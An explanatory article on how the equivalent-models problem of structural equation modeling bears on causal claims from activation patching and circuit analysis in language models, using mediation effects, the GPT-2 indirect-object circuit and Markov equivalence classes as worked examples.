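# Equivalent models and causal claims from activation patching and mediation analysis

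## Path models, mediation and activation patching

Structural equation modeling (SEM) is a family of statistical methods, common in psychology and the social sciences, for studying how variables affect one another. A researcher writes equations that specify which variables cause which and how strongly, then checks how well the equations reproduce the data. In activation patching, an experimental technique for artificial neural networks, a researcher runs a network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with values from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. Both methods share the theory of mediation analysis, which covers causes that act through intermediate variables.

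A well-known weakness of SEM is that several causal models can fit the same data exactly, so a good fit does not show which one is true. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, also judge explanations partly by fit. They propose that a small part of a network carries out a task, then check how closely that part alone reproduces the whole network's behavior. How far the weakness of SEM applies to such claims depends on what a patching experiment measures.

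### Total, direct and indirect effects

Researchers usually draw a structural equation model as a path diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The simplest diagram of mediation has a treatment X, an outcome Y and a mediator M, a variable through which the treatment has some of its effect. Arrows run from X to Y, from X to M and from M to Y. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Here the drug is X, aspirin intake is M and recovery is Y.

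If every relationship is linear, each arrow has one number, its path coefficient. Suppose the drug leads patients to take 2 extra tablets, each tablet adds 3 points to a recovery score, and the drug adds 4 points by itself. The direct effect is 4, the indirect effect is 2 × 3 = 6 and the total effect is 10. In symbols, if M = aX and Y = cX + bM, the direct effect of one unit of X is c, the indirect effect is ab and the total effect is c + ab.

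Neural networks are nonlinear, so the size of one effect can depend on the values of other variables. Pearl handles this by defining effects as differences between hypothetical outcomes. Suppose Y(1, M(0)) is the recovery of a patient who takes the drug (1) but whose aspirin intake stays where it would have been without the drug (0). The total effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), where both drug and aspirin change. The direct effect is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), where only the drug changes.

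The indirect effect changes only the aspirin, and it can be defined with or without the drug. Pearl withholds the drug and gives the patient the aspirin they would have taken with it, which yields Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) keeps the drug and removes the extra aspirin, which yields Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), because only this version adds to the direct effect to give the total effect. Pearl calls his version the natural indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls Pearl's version the pure indirect effect (PIE) and uses "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for the version that keeps the treatment. The two are equal in a linear model but differ when treatment and mediator interact.

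### Mediation analysis in language models

Nobody can measure these quantities for an individual patient. A researcher would have to find out how much aspirin the patient takes under treatment and then observe the same patient, untreated, taking that amount. In a neural network the measurement is possible, because a researcher can run the network repeatedly on the same input and change any internal value.

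Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this freedom to study gender bias in GPT-2. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the edit was the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

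They then treated individual components as mediators, like the aspirin. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the prompt "The nurse said that" and set the neuron to the value it takes on "The man said that". To measure the direct effect, they changed the prompt and held the neuron at its original value. The effects were concentrated in a few components. In a related experiment on attention heads, which are larger components, changing 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144.

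Much of the earlier work had relied on probes, small classifiers that predict some property of the text from a network's internal values. A probe can make accurate predictions from information that the network never uses. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), dates the first experiments that changed internal values to 2017 and 2018, and credits Vig and colleagues with making the approach popular. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, still introduces activation patching as an application of causal mediation analysis.

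### GPT-2 small and the indirect object task

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. These lists pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and the MLP works on each position separately. A head "attends" to a position to the extent that it draws information from there. Each head and MLP adds its output to the list at each position, and the running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the network turns the total at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one. An activation is any value computed along the way, such as the output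 of one head.

In a path diagram, the prompt is the treatment (X), a head's output is the mediator (M) and the logits are the outcome (Y). The residual stream carries everything else past the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues stress that every component in a transformer has such a route around it, so the diagram always includes an arrow from X to Y that avoids M.

The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They asked how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task goes by the name of indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind the average was 3.56, and the model preferred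 the right name 99.3% of the time. (A logit difference of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.)

### One patching experiment

To find out how much head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, both numbered from zero) contributes to the IOI task, a researcher proceeds as follows.

1. Clean run. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
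2. Corrupted run. Run it on a sentence with the same grammar and three unrelated names, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and save the output of head 8.6.
3. Patched run. Run the clean sentence again, but replace the output of head 8.6 with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
4. Comparison. Subtract the logit difference of the patched run from that of the clean run.

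Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for every head in the model on 1,000 sentence pairs. Patching head 8.6 lowered the logit difference by 1.21 on average, the largest drop for any single head.

Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, as here, is noising. The reverse procedure, denoising, puts a clean activation into a corrupted run: the researcher runs the sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, gives head 8.6 its output from the sentence about Mary and John, and looks at how much of the preference for "Mary" comes back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a fraction,

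(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a logit difference. A value of 1 means that the patch restored the clean behaviour completely, and 0 that it restored nothing. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. In the vocabulary of mediation, with the clean prompt as the treatment, noising measures the NIE and denoising the PIE.

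Ablation is the broader practice of removing a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average over many inputs or to its value on another input. Noising is therefore one form of ablation. Setting the activation to zero is crude because, as Wang and colleagues point out, later components may depend on its usual level. Their own results with zeros were noisy, and they preferred to use the average activation over sentences with three unrelated names (the ABC distribution). This average keeps what the sentences have in common, for instance that a head is passing on some name, but removes the information about which name it is.

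The choice of corrupted sentence determines what an experiment can find. Suppose the researcher had used "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer changes to "John". Both the original and corrupted sentences would then contain a repeated name, so a component that detected only that some name occurs twice would give the same output on each, and patching it would change nothing. Zhang and Nanda found that the method of corruption also mattered when they looked for the MLP layers that help GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recall facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the landmark's name with random noise, but the peak almost vanished when they replaced the name with another landmark's. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

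The choice of metric also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference because it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of both names equally, and because contributions to the residual stream affect it roughly additively. However, in a denoising run the corrupted model may strongly favour the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery.

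### The circuit and its score

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one for the IOI task with 26 of the model's 144 heads. They worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen connections. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching gives the same results whether component A influences the output through component B or acts on the output directly while B reads from A and amplifies the signal. Path patching can distinguish these two cases.

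The proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, which is "John" in the example.

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
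| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute to the answer mainly after ablation of the name movers |

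Evidence other than patching also supports these roles. For example, the name movers place an average attention of 0.59 on the indirect object, and in a separate test each copied its input name more than 95% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly, when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had missed nothing. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. The researchers kept the eight with the largest effects outside the existing groups, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and another favours "John".

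They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name "John" itself or the position where "John" first appeared in the sentence. To separate the two signals, they patched in outputs from altered sentences that reversed one signal and kept the other. Both signals affected the logit difference, but position had the larger effect. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact, 1.77 with only the name reversed, and −0.99 with only the position reversed, meaning that the model then preferred the wrong name.

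Wang and colleagues evaluated the whole circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. (This is unrelated to the faithfulness assumption in causal graph theory.) They replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over ABC sentences and left the MLPs unchanged. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the full performance.

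That figure depends on the method of ablation. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept the same 26 heads but replaced every other head's output, at all positions, with its output from a single matching ABC sentence, the shortfall was 1.44. Both numbers are correct, because a faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how the rest of the network is ablated.

This evidence supports the IOI circuit in detail, but it doesn't rule out three kinds of alternative. First, another circuit might fit as well. Removing the three name movers barely reduced the model's performance, so more than one set of heads may be able to reproduce the behaviour. Second, another measure of effect, such as denoising instead of noising or a different corrupted sentence, might pick out other heads with equal justification. Third, even if everyone agreed on the heads and the size of their effects, another interpretation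 of the same activations, such as a different account of what the S-inhibition heads pass on, might fit the experiments equally well.

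## Equivalent models in structural equation modeling

In structural equation modeling, statisticians can prove that some models with different arrows fit every data set equally well. For a small model, they can list all such rival explanations.

### What makes two models equivalent

SEM software works mainly from covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of variables varies together. (For standardized variables, which have mean 0 and variance 1, covariances are correlations.) A model's path coefficients and error variances imply a covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances for all its variables. The software looks for the parameter values whose implied matrix is closest to the observed one, and fit statistics such as chi-square summarize the remaining gap.

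Two models are equivalent if they can produce the same covariance matrices. Let Σ₁(θ₁) be the matrix that model 1 implies at parameter values θ₁, and define Σ₂(θ₂) likewise for model 2. The models are equivalent if for every θ₁ there is a θ₂ such that Σ₂(θ₂) = Σ₁(θ₁), and vice versa. Spirtes, Richardson and colleagues call this covariance equivalence in *Using Path Diagrams as a Structural Equation Modelling Tool*. They point out that equivalent models with the same degrees of freedom also have the same p-value and the same AIC and BIC, two scores that penalize a model for extra parameters. The degrees of freedom are the number of distinct variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters. Collecting more data doesn't distinguish the models, because the fit of both changes by the same amount.

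Equivalent models must fit every data set equally well. Bentler and Satorra (2010), in *Testing Model Nesting and Equivalence*, give an example of two models that fit equally well only by coincidence. One model fixes the variance of X at 1 and leaves everything else free, while the other fixes the variance of Y at 1. If both variances happen to equal 1 in the data, both models fit perfectly, but on almost any other data their fit differs. They therefore start their numerical test for equivalence from a random sample, where such coincidences are very unlikely. They fit one model to the sample, save the covariance matrix it implies, and fit the other model to that matrix as if it were data. If the fit is perfect and the degrees of freedom are equal, the models are equivalent.

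A model is identified if each of its parameters has a unique solution. Breckler (1990), in *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology*, illustrates this by comparing x + 3 = 5, which has one solution for x, with a + b = 5, which has many solutions for a and b. Even when a model is identified, so that every arrow has a unique coefficient, it can still have many equivalent models with different arrows.

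Models can also fit almost equally well without being equivalent. Breckler's example is a model of class attendance that Fredricks and Dossett published in 1983, in which attitudes, social norms and past attendance influence intentions, which influence attendance. With 236 participants, its chi-square was 55.6 on 36 degrees of freedom. Breckler swapped attitudes and intentions in the diagram and got 56.3, again on 36 degrees of freedom. These two models imply different covariances, so a large enough sample could in principle distinguish them, which no sample could do for equivalent models.

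### How to generate equivalents

To find equivalents of a model, a researcher can change one connection at a time and check that the implied covariances stay the same. Stelzl published rules for such changes in 1986. The simplest case is a chain in which X affects Y only through M:

```
X → M → Y     original chain
X ← M → Y     first arrow reversed
X ← M ← Y     both arrows reversed
```

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, explain why these reversals make no difference. To specify the original chain, a researcher needs P(X), P(M given X) and P(Y given M). If the first arrow is reversed, the researcher needs P(M), P(X given M) and P(Y given M). P(X) × P(M given X) and P(M) × P(X given M) both equal the joint probability of X and M, so the probabilities for one diagram determine those for the other. The same argument applies to the arrow between M and Y.

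In 1990 Lee and Hershberger condensed Stelzl's rules into a single replacing rule. It allows a researcher to reverse an arrow, or to replace it with a double-headed arrow, if the variables at its two ends have the same other causes. A double-headed arrow means that the errors of two variables are correlated, usually because something unmeasured affects both. In the mediation model, X is the only other cause of both M and Y, so the rule applies to the arrow between them:

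```
     X               X               X
   ↙   ↘           ↙   ↘           ↙   ↘
 M   →   Y       M   ←   Y       M   ↔   Y
```

Controlling for X leaves a single association between M and Y, which any of the three connections can reproduce.

The replacing rule sometimes fails, however. Chen and Pearl, in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, describe a counterexample with a fourth variable, W, whose error is correlated with that of M:

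```
         X                       X
       ↙   ↘                   ↙   ↘
W ↔  M   →   Y          W ↔  M   ↔   Y
```

M and Y still have the same other cause, X, so the rule permits the replacement. But in the diagram on the left, W is correlated with Y, because W is correlated with M and M affects Y. In the diagram on the right, M no longer affects Y and the model implies that W and Y are uncorrelated, so data could distinguish the two models.

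Verma and Pearl found a criterion that avoids this trial and error for acyclic diagrams without double-headed arrows. Two such diagrams are equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same v-structures. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow connects them in either direction. A v-structure consists of two arrows that meet at a variable, where the variables they come from are not adjacent:

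```
X → M ← Y     v-structure at M
```

This diagram has the same adjacencies as the chain but isn't equivalent to it. In the chain, X and Y are usually correlated, and the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of M. In the v-structure, X and Y are uncorrelated overall but usually become correlated among cases with the same value of M. Suppose that rain (X) and a sprinkler (Y) are independent and that either can make the pavement wet (M). On days when the pavement is wet, the sprinkler is more likely to have been on if it didn't rain.

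The criterion works because these patterns are all we can learn about such a diagram from the data. All the acyclic diagrams that imply the same conditional independencies form a Markov equivalence class. For linear models with independent, normally distributed errors, this is the same as the class of models with identical fit. When errors are correlated, equivalent models must still imply the same conditional independencies, but models that do so are not always equivalent. Chen and Pearl wrote in 2015 that no complete criterion was known for such models.

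Equivalent models can disagree about the direction of every arrow or only some of them. Spirtes and colleagues discuss a model by Aberle of how four features of American Indian societies developed: the division of labour between the sexes, where married couples lived, who held land and how people traced descent. Eight diagrams are equivalent, and no arrow has the same direction in all eight. In other classes, some arrows never change direction. If X → M ← Y is a v-structure and M also has an arrow to a variable Z that is not adjacent to X or Y, reversing that arrow would create new v-structures. All three arrows therefore have the same direction in every model in the class, so evidence for the class is evidence for their directions.

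### One set of correlations, two mediation models

Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) illustrate the consequences for mediation analysis in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*. Their example has three standardized variables, with correlations of 0.10 between X and M, 0.47 between M and Y, and 0.74 between X and Y. They stipulate that the mediation model, in which M affects Y, is true and compare it with a reversed model, in which Y affects M.

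The coefficients follow from tracing rules that the geneticist Sewell Wright introduced in 1921. To find the correlation that a diagram implies between two variables, multiply the coefficients along each route between them, leave out any route on which two arrowheads meet, and add the products. With a, b and c again standing for the arrows from X to M, M to Y and X to Y, the mediation model implies

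- r(XM) = a
- r(XY) = c + ab
- r(MY) = b + ac

The last line has two terms because M affects Y directly and X affects both. Solving the three equations gives

- a = 0.10
- b = (0.47 − 0.10 × 0.74) / (1 − 0.10²) = 0.396 / 0.99 = 0.40
- c = 0.74 − 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.70

The indirect effect of X on Y through M is ab = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04.

In the reversed model M and Y exchange places. Let a′ be the coefficient from X to Y, b′ the coefficient from Y to M and c′ the coefficient from X to M. The same steps give

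- a′ = 0.74
- b′ = (0.47 − 0.10 × 0.74) / (1 − 0.74²) = 0.396 / 0.4524 = 0.88
- c′ = 0.10 − 0.74 × 0.88 = −0.55

The indirect effect, now of X on M through Y, is a′b′ = 0.74 × 0.88 = 0.65.

```
  Mediation model            Reversed model

         X                          X
 0.10  ↙   ↘  0.70        −0.55  ↙   ↘  0.74
     M   →   Y                  M   ←   Y
        0.40                       0.88
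```

Both models reproduce all three correlations exactly. For instance, the reversed model implies a correlation between M and Y of 0.88 + 0.74 × (−0.55), which rounds to 0.47. Each model has three coefficients to match three correlations, so a perfect fit was guaranteed whatever the data and is not evidence for either model.

The two models even imply the same total effects of X, which are 0.74 on Y and 0.10 on M. They differ in what would happen if someone changed M directly. Raising M by one standard deviation would raise Y by 0.40 standard deviations under the mediation model, but would not change Y under the reversed model.

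Equivalent models can also all fit the data badly. The chain X → M → Y has no direct arrow from X to Y, so it implies a correlation between them of 0.10 × 0.47, or about 0.05, but the observed correlation is 0.74. This is strong evidence against the chain, and equally strong evidence against the two other diagrams that are equivalent to it.

Some researchers have tried to choose between such models by looking at the coefficients. Cintron and Thoemmes report that it is not unusual for journal reviewers to ask for a second analysis with some arrows reversed, in the belief that the model with the significant indirect effect is more plausible. Their example contradicts this belief, because the false model has by far the larger indirect effect. Breckler wrote that differences in individual parameters provide "some basis" for distinguishing equivalent models, and he suggested preferring models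 in which every relationship is statistically reliable. In the same example, this could lead researchers to reject the true model, because its indirect effect of 0.04 could easily fail to reach significance in a moderately sized sample.

Further assumptions can sometimes settle the direction of an arrow. For example, if the errors are not normally distributed, the data may contain information about direction that covariances leave out. Cintron and Thoemmes mention methods that use this information, but their own analysis uses only the usual linear models and covariances.

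### How many equivalents the mediation model has

The number of equivalent models depends on which connections a researcher will consider. In the mediation model, all three pairs of variables are adjacent, so no v-structure is possible. Any other acyclic diagram that connects all three pairs is therefore equivalent.

| Connections allowed for each pair | Calculation | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| → or ← | 2 × 2 × 2, minus 2 cycles | 6 |
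| →, ← or ↔ | 3 × 3 × 3, minus 2 cycles | 25 |
| →, ← or ↔, with cycles included | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| →, ←, ↔, or ↔ together with → or ← | 5 × 5 × 5, minus 16 cycles | 109 |

Without hidden causes there are six diagrams, one for each order in which X, M and Y could affect one another. Cintron and Thoemmes leave out the two cycles, X → M → Y → X and its reverse, because a Markov equivalence class contains only acyclic diagrams.

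The count of 25 also includes models in which a hidden cause is the only reason two variables are correlated. All 25 models are identified, because each pair of variables has at most one connection and there are again three coefficients for three correlations. Chen and Pearl give the general rule that an acyclic model is identified if no two variables have both a single-headed and a double-headed arrow between them.

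Other authors report 27 models because they don't subtract the two cycles. Breckler, for example, wrote that a model with three interconnected variables has "at least 26 other" equivalents, which makes 27 with the original.

Cintron and Thoemmes reach 109 by also allowing a pair of variables to have both kinds of connection at once, for example when M affects Y and a hidden cause affects both. Each pair then has five options, which gives 125 combinations. In a cycle, all three arrows point the same way around, and each pair may or may not also share a hidden cause. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cyclic combinations in each direction, or 16 in total, and excluding them leaves 109.

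Of these 109 models, 84 are not identified. Suppose that X affects both M and Y, that M affects Y with coefficient b, and that the errors of M and Y have covariance d. With the correlations from the example, the data require only that

0.99b + d = 0.396.

If there is no hidden cause, d is 0 and b is 0.40. If the hidden cause accounts for the whole association, b is 0 and d is 0.396. The values b = 0.20 and d = 0.198 fit just as well. As with the equation a + b = 5, many pairs of values satisfy this model, so its fit doesn't show how much M affects Y.

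These counts treat a double-headed arrow as a correlation between errors. A separate hidden cause for each pair of variables cannot always produce the same correlations. Spirtes and colleagues consider three variables that all have correlations of 0.99 with one another. A model with correlated errors can reproduce them, but a model with three independent hidden causes, each affecting one pair, cannot, because each variable would have to share nearly all of its variance with each of the other two through unrelated causes. If the three correlations are equal, such a model can reach 0.5 at most. A single hidden cause that affects all three variables can produce the 0.99 correlations. Since researchers can add hidden variables without limit, the 109 types of diagram represent an infinite number of possible models.

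Knowledge about a study, such as whether researchers assigned X at random, can rule out many of these diagrams, but sometimes it rules out none. Cintron and Thoemmes discuss 2021 research by Ruisch and colleagues on whether people with more taste papillae are more sensitive to disgust and therefore more politically conservative. Politics could affect the density of papillae, since a large study attributed only 40% of the variation in density to genes and the rest to habits such as smoking and drinking, which could be related to politics. Conservatism could also influence answers to the disgust questionnaire, because some items touched on subjects such as sex education. Cintron and Thoemmes conclude that none of the 109 diagrams can be excluded. Ruisch and colleagues had themselves warned against a causal interpretation.

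### How published studies dealt with equivalents

For a long time, researchers who used SEM rarely mentioned this problem. Breckler reviewed 72 articles from four journals of personality and social psychology, published between 1977 and 1987. Only one acknowledged a specific equivalent model, although he found that plausible alternatives were easy to construct in most cases. In 29 of the articles, the researchers tested only how well their measurements captured underlying traits, without arrows between the traits. The other 43 proposed a structure of effects, and at least 42 of them named no specific equivalent. Breckler still found causal phrases such as "a affects b" in 29 of the 72 articles, including 11 of the 44 that used data from a single point in time.

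One of his cases shows how much can depend on an unmentioned rival. Bagozzi and Burnkrant had proposed in 1979 that people's feelings and beliefs about something both influence their behaviour towards it. The coefficient for feelings was 0.65 and the coefficient for beliefs 0.23, and they concluded that feelings had about three times the impact. Breckler reversed both arrows, so that behaviour influenced feelings and beliefs, and the fit was identical. The reversed model has a theory behind it too: according to self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes partly from what they have done. A model in which feelings, beliefs and behaviour are merely correlated, as three parts of a single attitude, also fits equally well. (Apart from equivalence, the comparison of 0.65 with 0.23 was weak. With only 62 participants, the difference between the coefficients was not statistically significant.)

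MacCallum and colleagues (1993), in *The Problem of Equivalent Models in Applications of Covariance Structure Analysis*, examined 53 published applications. They found that equivalent models existed routinely, often in large numbers, and that empirical studies almost universally ignored them. They also studied three applications in detail and found that equivalent models could offer meaningful alternative explanations of the data. In one case, described by Bentler and Satorra, they found three equivalents to a model from educational psychology by Meece, Blumenfeld and Hoyle.

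In *Principles and Practice in Reporting Structural Equation Analyses*, McDonald and Ho reviewed 41 reports published in psychology journals between 1995 and 1997. The researchers seemed to have had some reason for the arrows they drew, but no report justified the presence or absence of every single-headed arrow. Most gave no reasons for including or omitting double-headed arrows. Leaving out a double-headed arrow amounts to claiming that two variables have no unmeasured common cause, and McDonald and Ho call the possibility of such causes "the Achilles heel of SEM".

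The problem extended beyond psychology. Henley, Shook and Peterson (2006), in *The Presence of Equivalent Models in Strategic Management Research*, examined 109 studies of business strategy and found that equivalent models were a cause for concern in most of them. They also used a published article to show how an equivalent model could affect its conclusions. Neither their survey nor the earlier ones measured how often the published model was wrong. Because the rival models fit the data equally well, that would have required evidence from outside the data.

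## What interventions on a network settle

The claim that circuits inherit the weakness of SEM rests on a short argument:

1. If rival explanations fit all the evidence equally well, the evidence doesn't show which one is true.
2. Researchers accept a circuit because it fits, in the sense that it reproduces the network's behaviour.
3. Rival circuits sometimes fit equally well.
4. In those cases, the evidence doesn't show which circuit is right.

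In structural equation modelling (SEM), the standard view is that passing a test makes a model's causal assumptions more credible but doesn't prove them (Bollen and Pearl, 2012, *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the same idea to networks. In their account, an equivalence class contains the hypotheses that researchers can't tell apart from their interactions with the model, so its size depends on what the researchers can do. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

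There is some evidence that researchers accept circuits because they fit the model's behavior. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten interpretability papers, including the one on the IOI circuit. In five, the researchers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions this requires. Three more partly did so, and the other two were critiques of such scores. Lin and Liu chose this small sample deliberately, and only one person coded it. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers with similar results, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The audits therefore document a common practice but don't measure its frequency. The best work also doesn't rely on fit alone, since Wang and colleagues checked attention patterns and copying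 as well as faithfulness.

Tests can also fail to single out one circuit. In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about choosing between circuits in a toy network, several subcircuits passed the same tests perfectly.

The weakest part of the argument is the word "all". Two circuits with the same faithfulness score match on only one kind of evidence, so another experiment may distinguish them, whereas more data of the same kind can never distinguish equivalent structural equation models. When models are equally compatible with the data, Bollen and Pearl advise comparing them under experimental conditions, and interpretability researchers can run far more experiments than psychologists can.

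### How a study's design removes rivals

Cintron and Thoemmes use a 2021 study by Shuman and colleagues to show how much an experiment can achieve even in psychology. Shuman and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read about different types of protest (X), then asked them how constructively disruptive the protest was (M) and how far they supported concessions to the protesters (Y).

Because chance alone determined X, neither M nor Y could have affected it, and no hidden cause could have affected both X and another variable. This rules out every diagram with an arrowhead at X. Of the 109 diagrams equivalent to the mediation model, five remain, and three of these are identified. In all five, X affects both M and Y. They differ in what connects M and Y, which can be an arrow in either direction, a hidden common cause, or a hidden common cause together with an arrow in either direction.

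Knowing the order of the variables also helps, although less than one might expect. Cintron and Thoemmes count the identified diagrams that remain as a researcher adds assumptions:

| Assumptions | Identified diagrams left |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| X comes before M | 17 |
| X also comes before Y | 12 |
| M also comes before Y | 8 |
| No pair has a hidden common cause | 1 |

Eight diagrams remain possible even when the complete time order is known, because each of the three correlations could come from a hidden cause instead of an arrow. Only the last assumption rules out all of them except the mediation model.

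The protest study can't fully justify that assumption. Participants answered the questions about M and Y in one questionnaire, so the order of the two rests on theory. It seems more plausible that perceived disruption influences support for concessions than the reverse, and accepting this order reduces the five diagrams to three. But people who already sympathize with protesters might both see a protest as constructive and support concessions, and randomly assigning X doesn't prevent this. A researcher who chooses the published model has to assume that such confounding is exactly zero, which Cintron and Thoemmes consider implausible for this study.

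### Setting the mediator directly

In the earlier numerical example, randomizing X does not distinguish the mediation model from the reversed model, because X comes first in both. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change M or Y directly.

Suppose the researcher could set M one unit higher than it would otherwise be, and in a separate experiment do the same with Y. Given the same three correlations, the five diagrams predict different results:

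| Connection between M and Y | Change in Y when M rises by 1 | Change in M when Y rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M → Y | 0.40 | 0 |
| M ← Y | 0 | 0.88 |
| M ↔ Y | 0 | 0 |
| M → Y and M ↔ Y | another nonzero value | 0 |
| M ← Y and M ↔ Y | 0 | another nonzero value |

The experiment on M alone distinguishes the mediation model from its reversed rival. It also solves the identification problem. Without it, the data show only that 0.99b + d = 0.396, where b is the effect of M on Y and d is the covariance due to a hidden cause. If Y rises by 0.20 in the experiment, b is 0.20 and d is 0.198. If Y rises by 0.40, b is 0.40 and d is zero, so there is no confounding.

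Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, extend the definition of equivalence to experiments like these. Two acyclic diagrams are interventionally equivalent, relative to a list of experiments, if they can produce exactly the same distributions of the variables across the whole list. There is a simple way to check this. For each experiment, delete every arrow into the variables that the researcher sets, since their values no longer depend on their usual causes. The diagrams are equivalent if in every experiment the remaining arrows have the same adjacencies and the same v-structures. (The rule requires that each variable is left alone in at least one experiment, which is always true if the researcher also observes the undisturbed system.)

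Under the rule, which of the six mediation diagrams without hidden causes an experiment can distinguish depends on the variable the researcher sets. If the researcher observes the system and also sets X, the mediation model and the reversed model remain equivalent, because neither has an arrow into X to remove. If the researcher instead sets M, the arrow from Y to M disappears from the reversed model, while the arrow from M to Y remains in the mediation model. The mediation model is then not equivalent to any of the other five diagrams.

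### Why a network meets these conditions

Every arrow in the protest study is a hypothesis, whereas the program that runs a neural network specifies the network's arrows. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) puts it, "the compute graph is the causal graph".

The conditions that Cintron and Thoemmes had to argue for therefore hold by construction. The researcher chooses the prompt, so nothing inside the network can affect X. Later layers take input only from earlier ones, which fixes the direction of every arrow. Each activation follows from the prompt and the network's weights, so no outside cause can affect two components at once. Two components can still have a common cause in an earlier layer, but the researcher can record it and hold it constant. The researcher can also set any activation to any value.

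Correlations between activations can still mislead, as they do with probes. Joshi and colleagues point out that if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusal by separate routes. Researchers can test this by changing the later layer's activations and watching the output.

Much of SEM is about finding which variables affect which others. In a neural network, we mostly know this from the wiring before running any experiment. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to all downstream neurons, and so only reproduce the network's architecture. Patching experiments are useful because they measure how much a connection matters for a particular behaviour.

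Networks do lack one source of information that social scientists have. Statistical methods for discovering causal diagrams rely on conditional independencies, and they fail when variables determine one another exactly. Suppose a tiny network computes A = 2X and then B = 3A, so its diagram is X → A → B. Among runs with the same X, A never varies, so it has no remaining association with B, and a discovery method would remove the arrow between them. Among runs with the same B, neither X nor A varies, so the method would also remove the arrow between X and A. The resulting diagram would have no arrows, even though all three variables are perfectly correlated.

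Such methods assume causal faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the diagram. According to *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, no diagram of a network's activations can satisfy this assumption, because each neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. Hauser and Bühlmann's proofs also assume enough randomness that every combination of values is possible. They conjecture that their result holds without this randomness.

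An experiment avoids the difficulty. If the researcher leaves X at 1 and sets A to 5, B changes from 6 to 15, which shows that A affects B. A researcher can thus learn less about causes from passively recorded activations than from survey data, but much more by intervening on the same network.

### Combining two worlds

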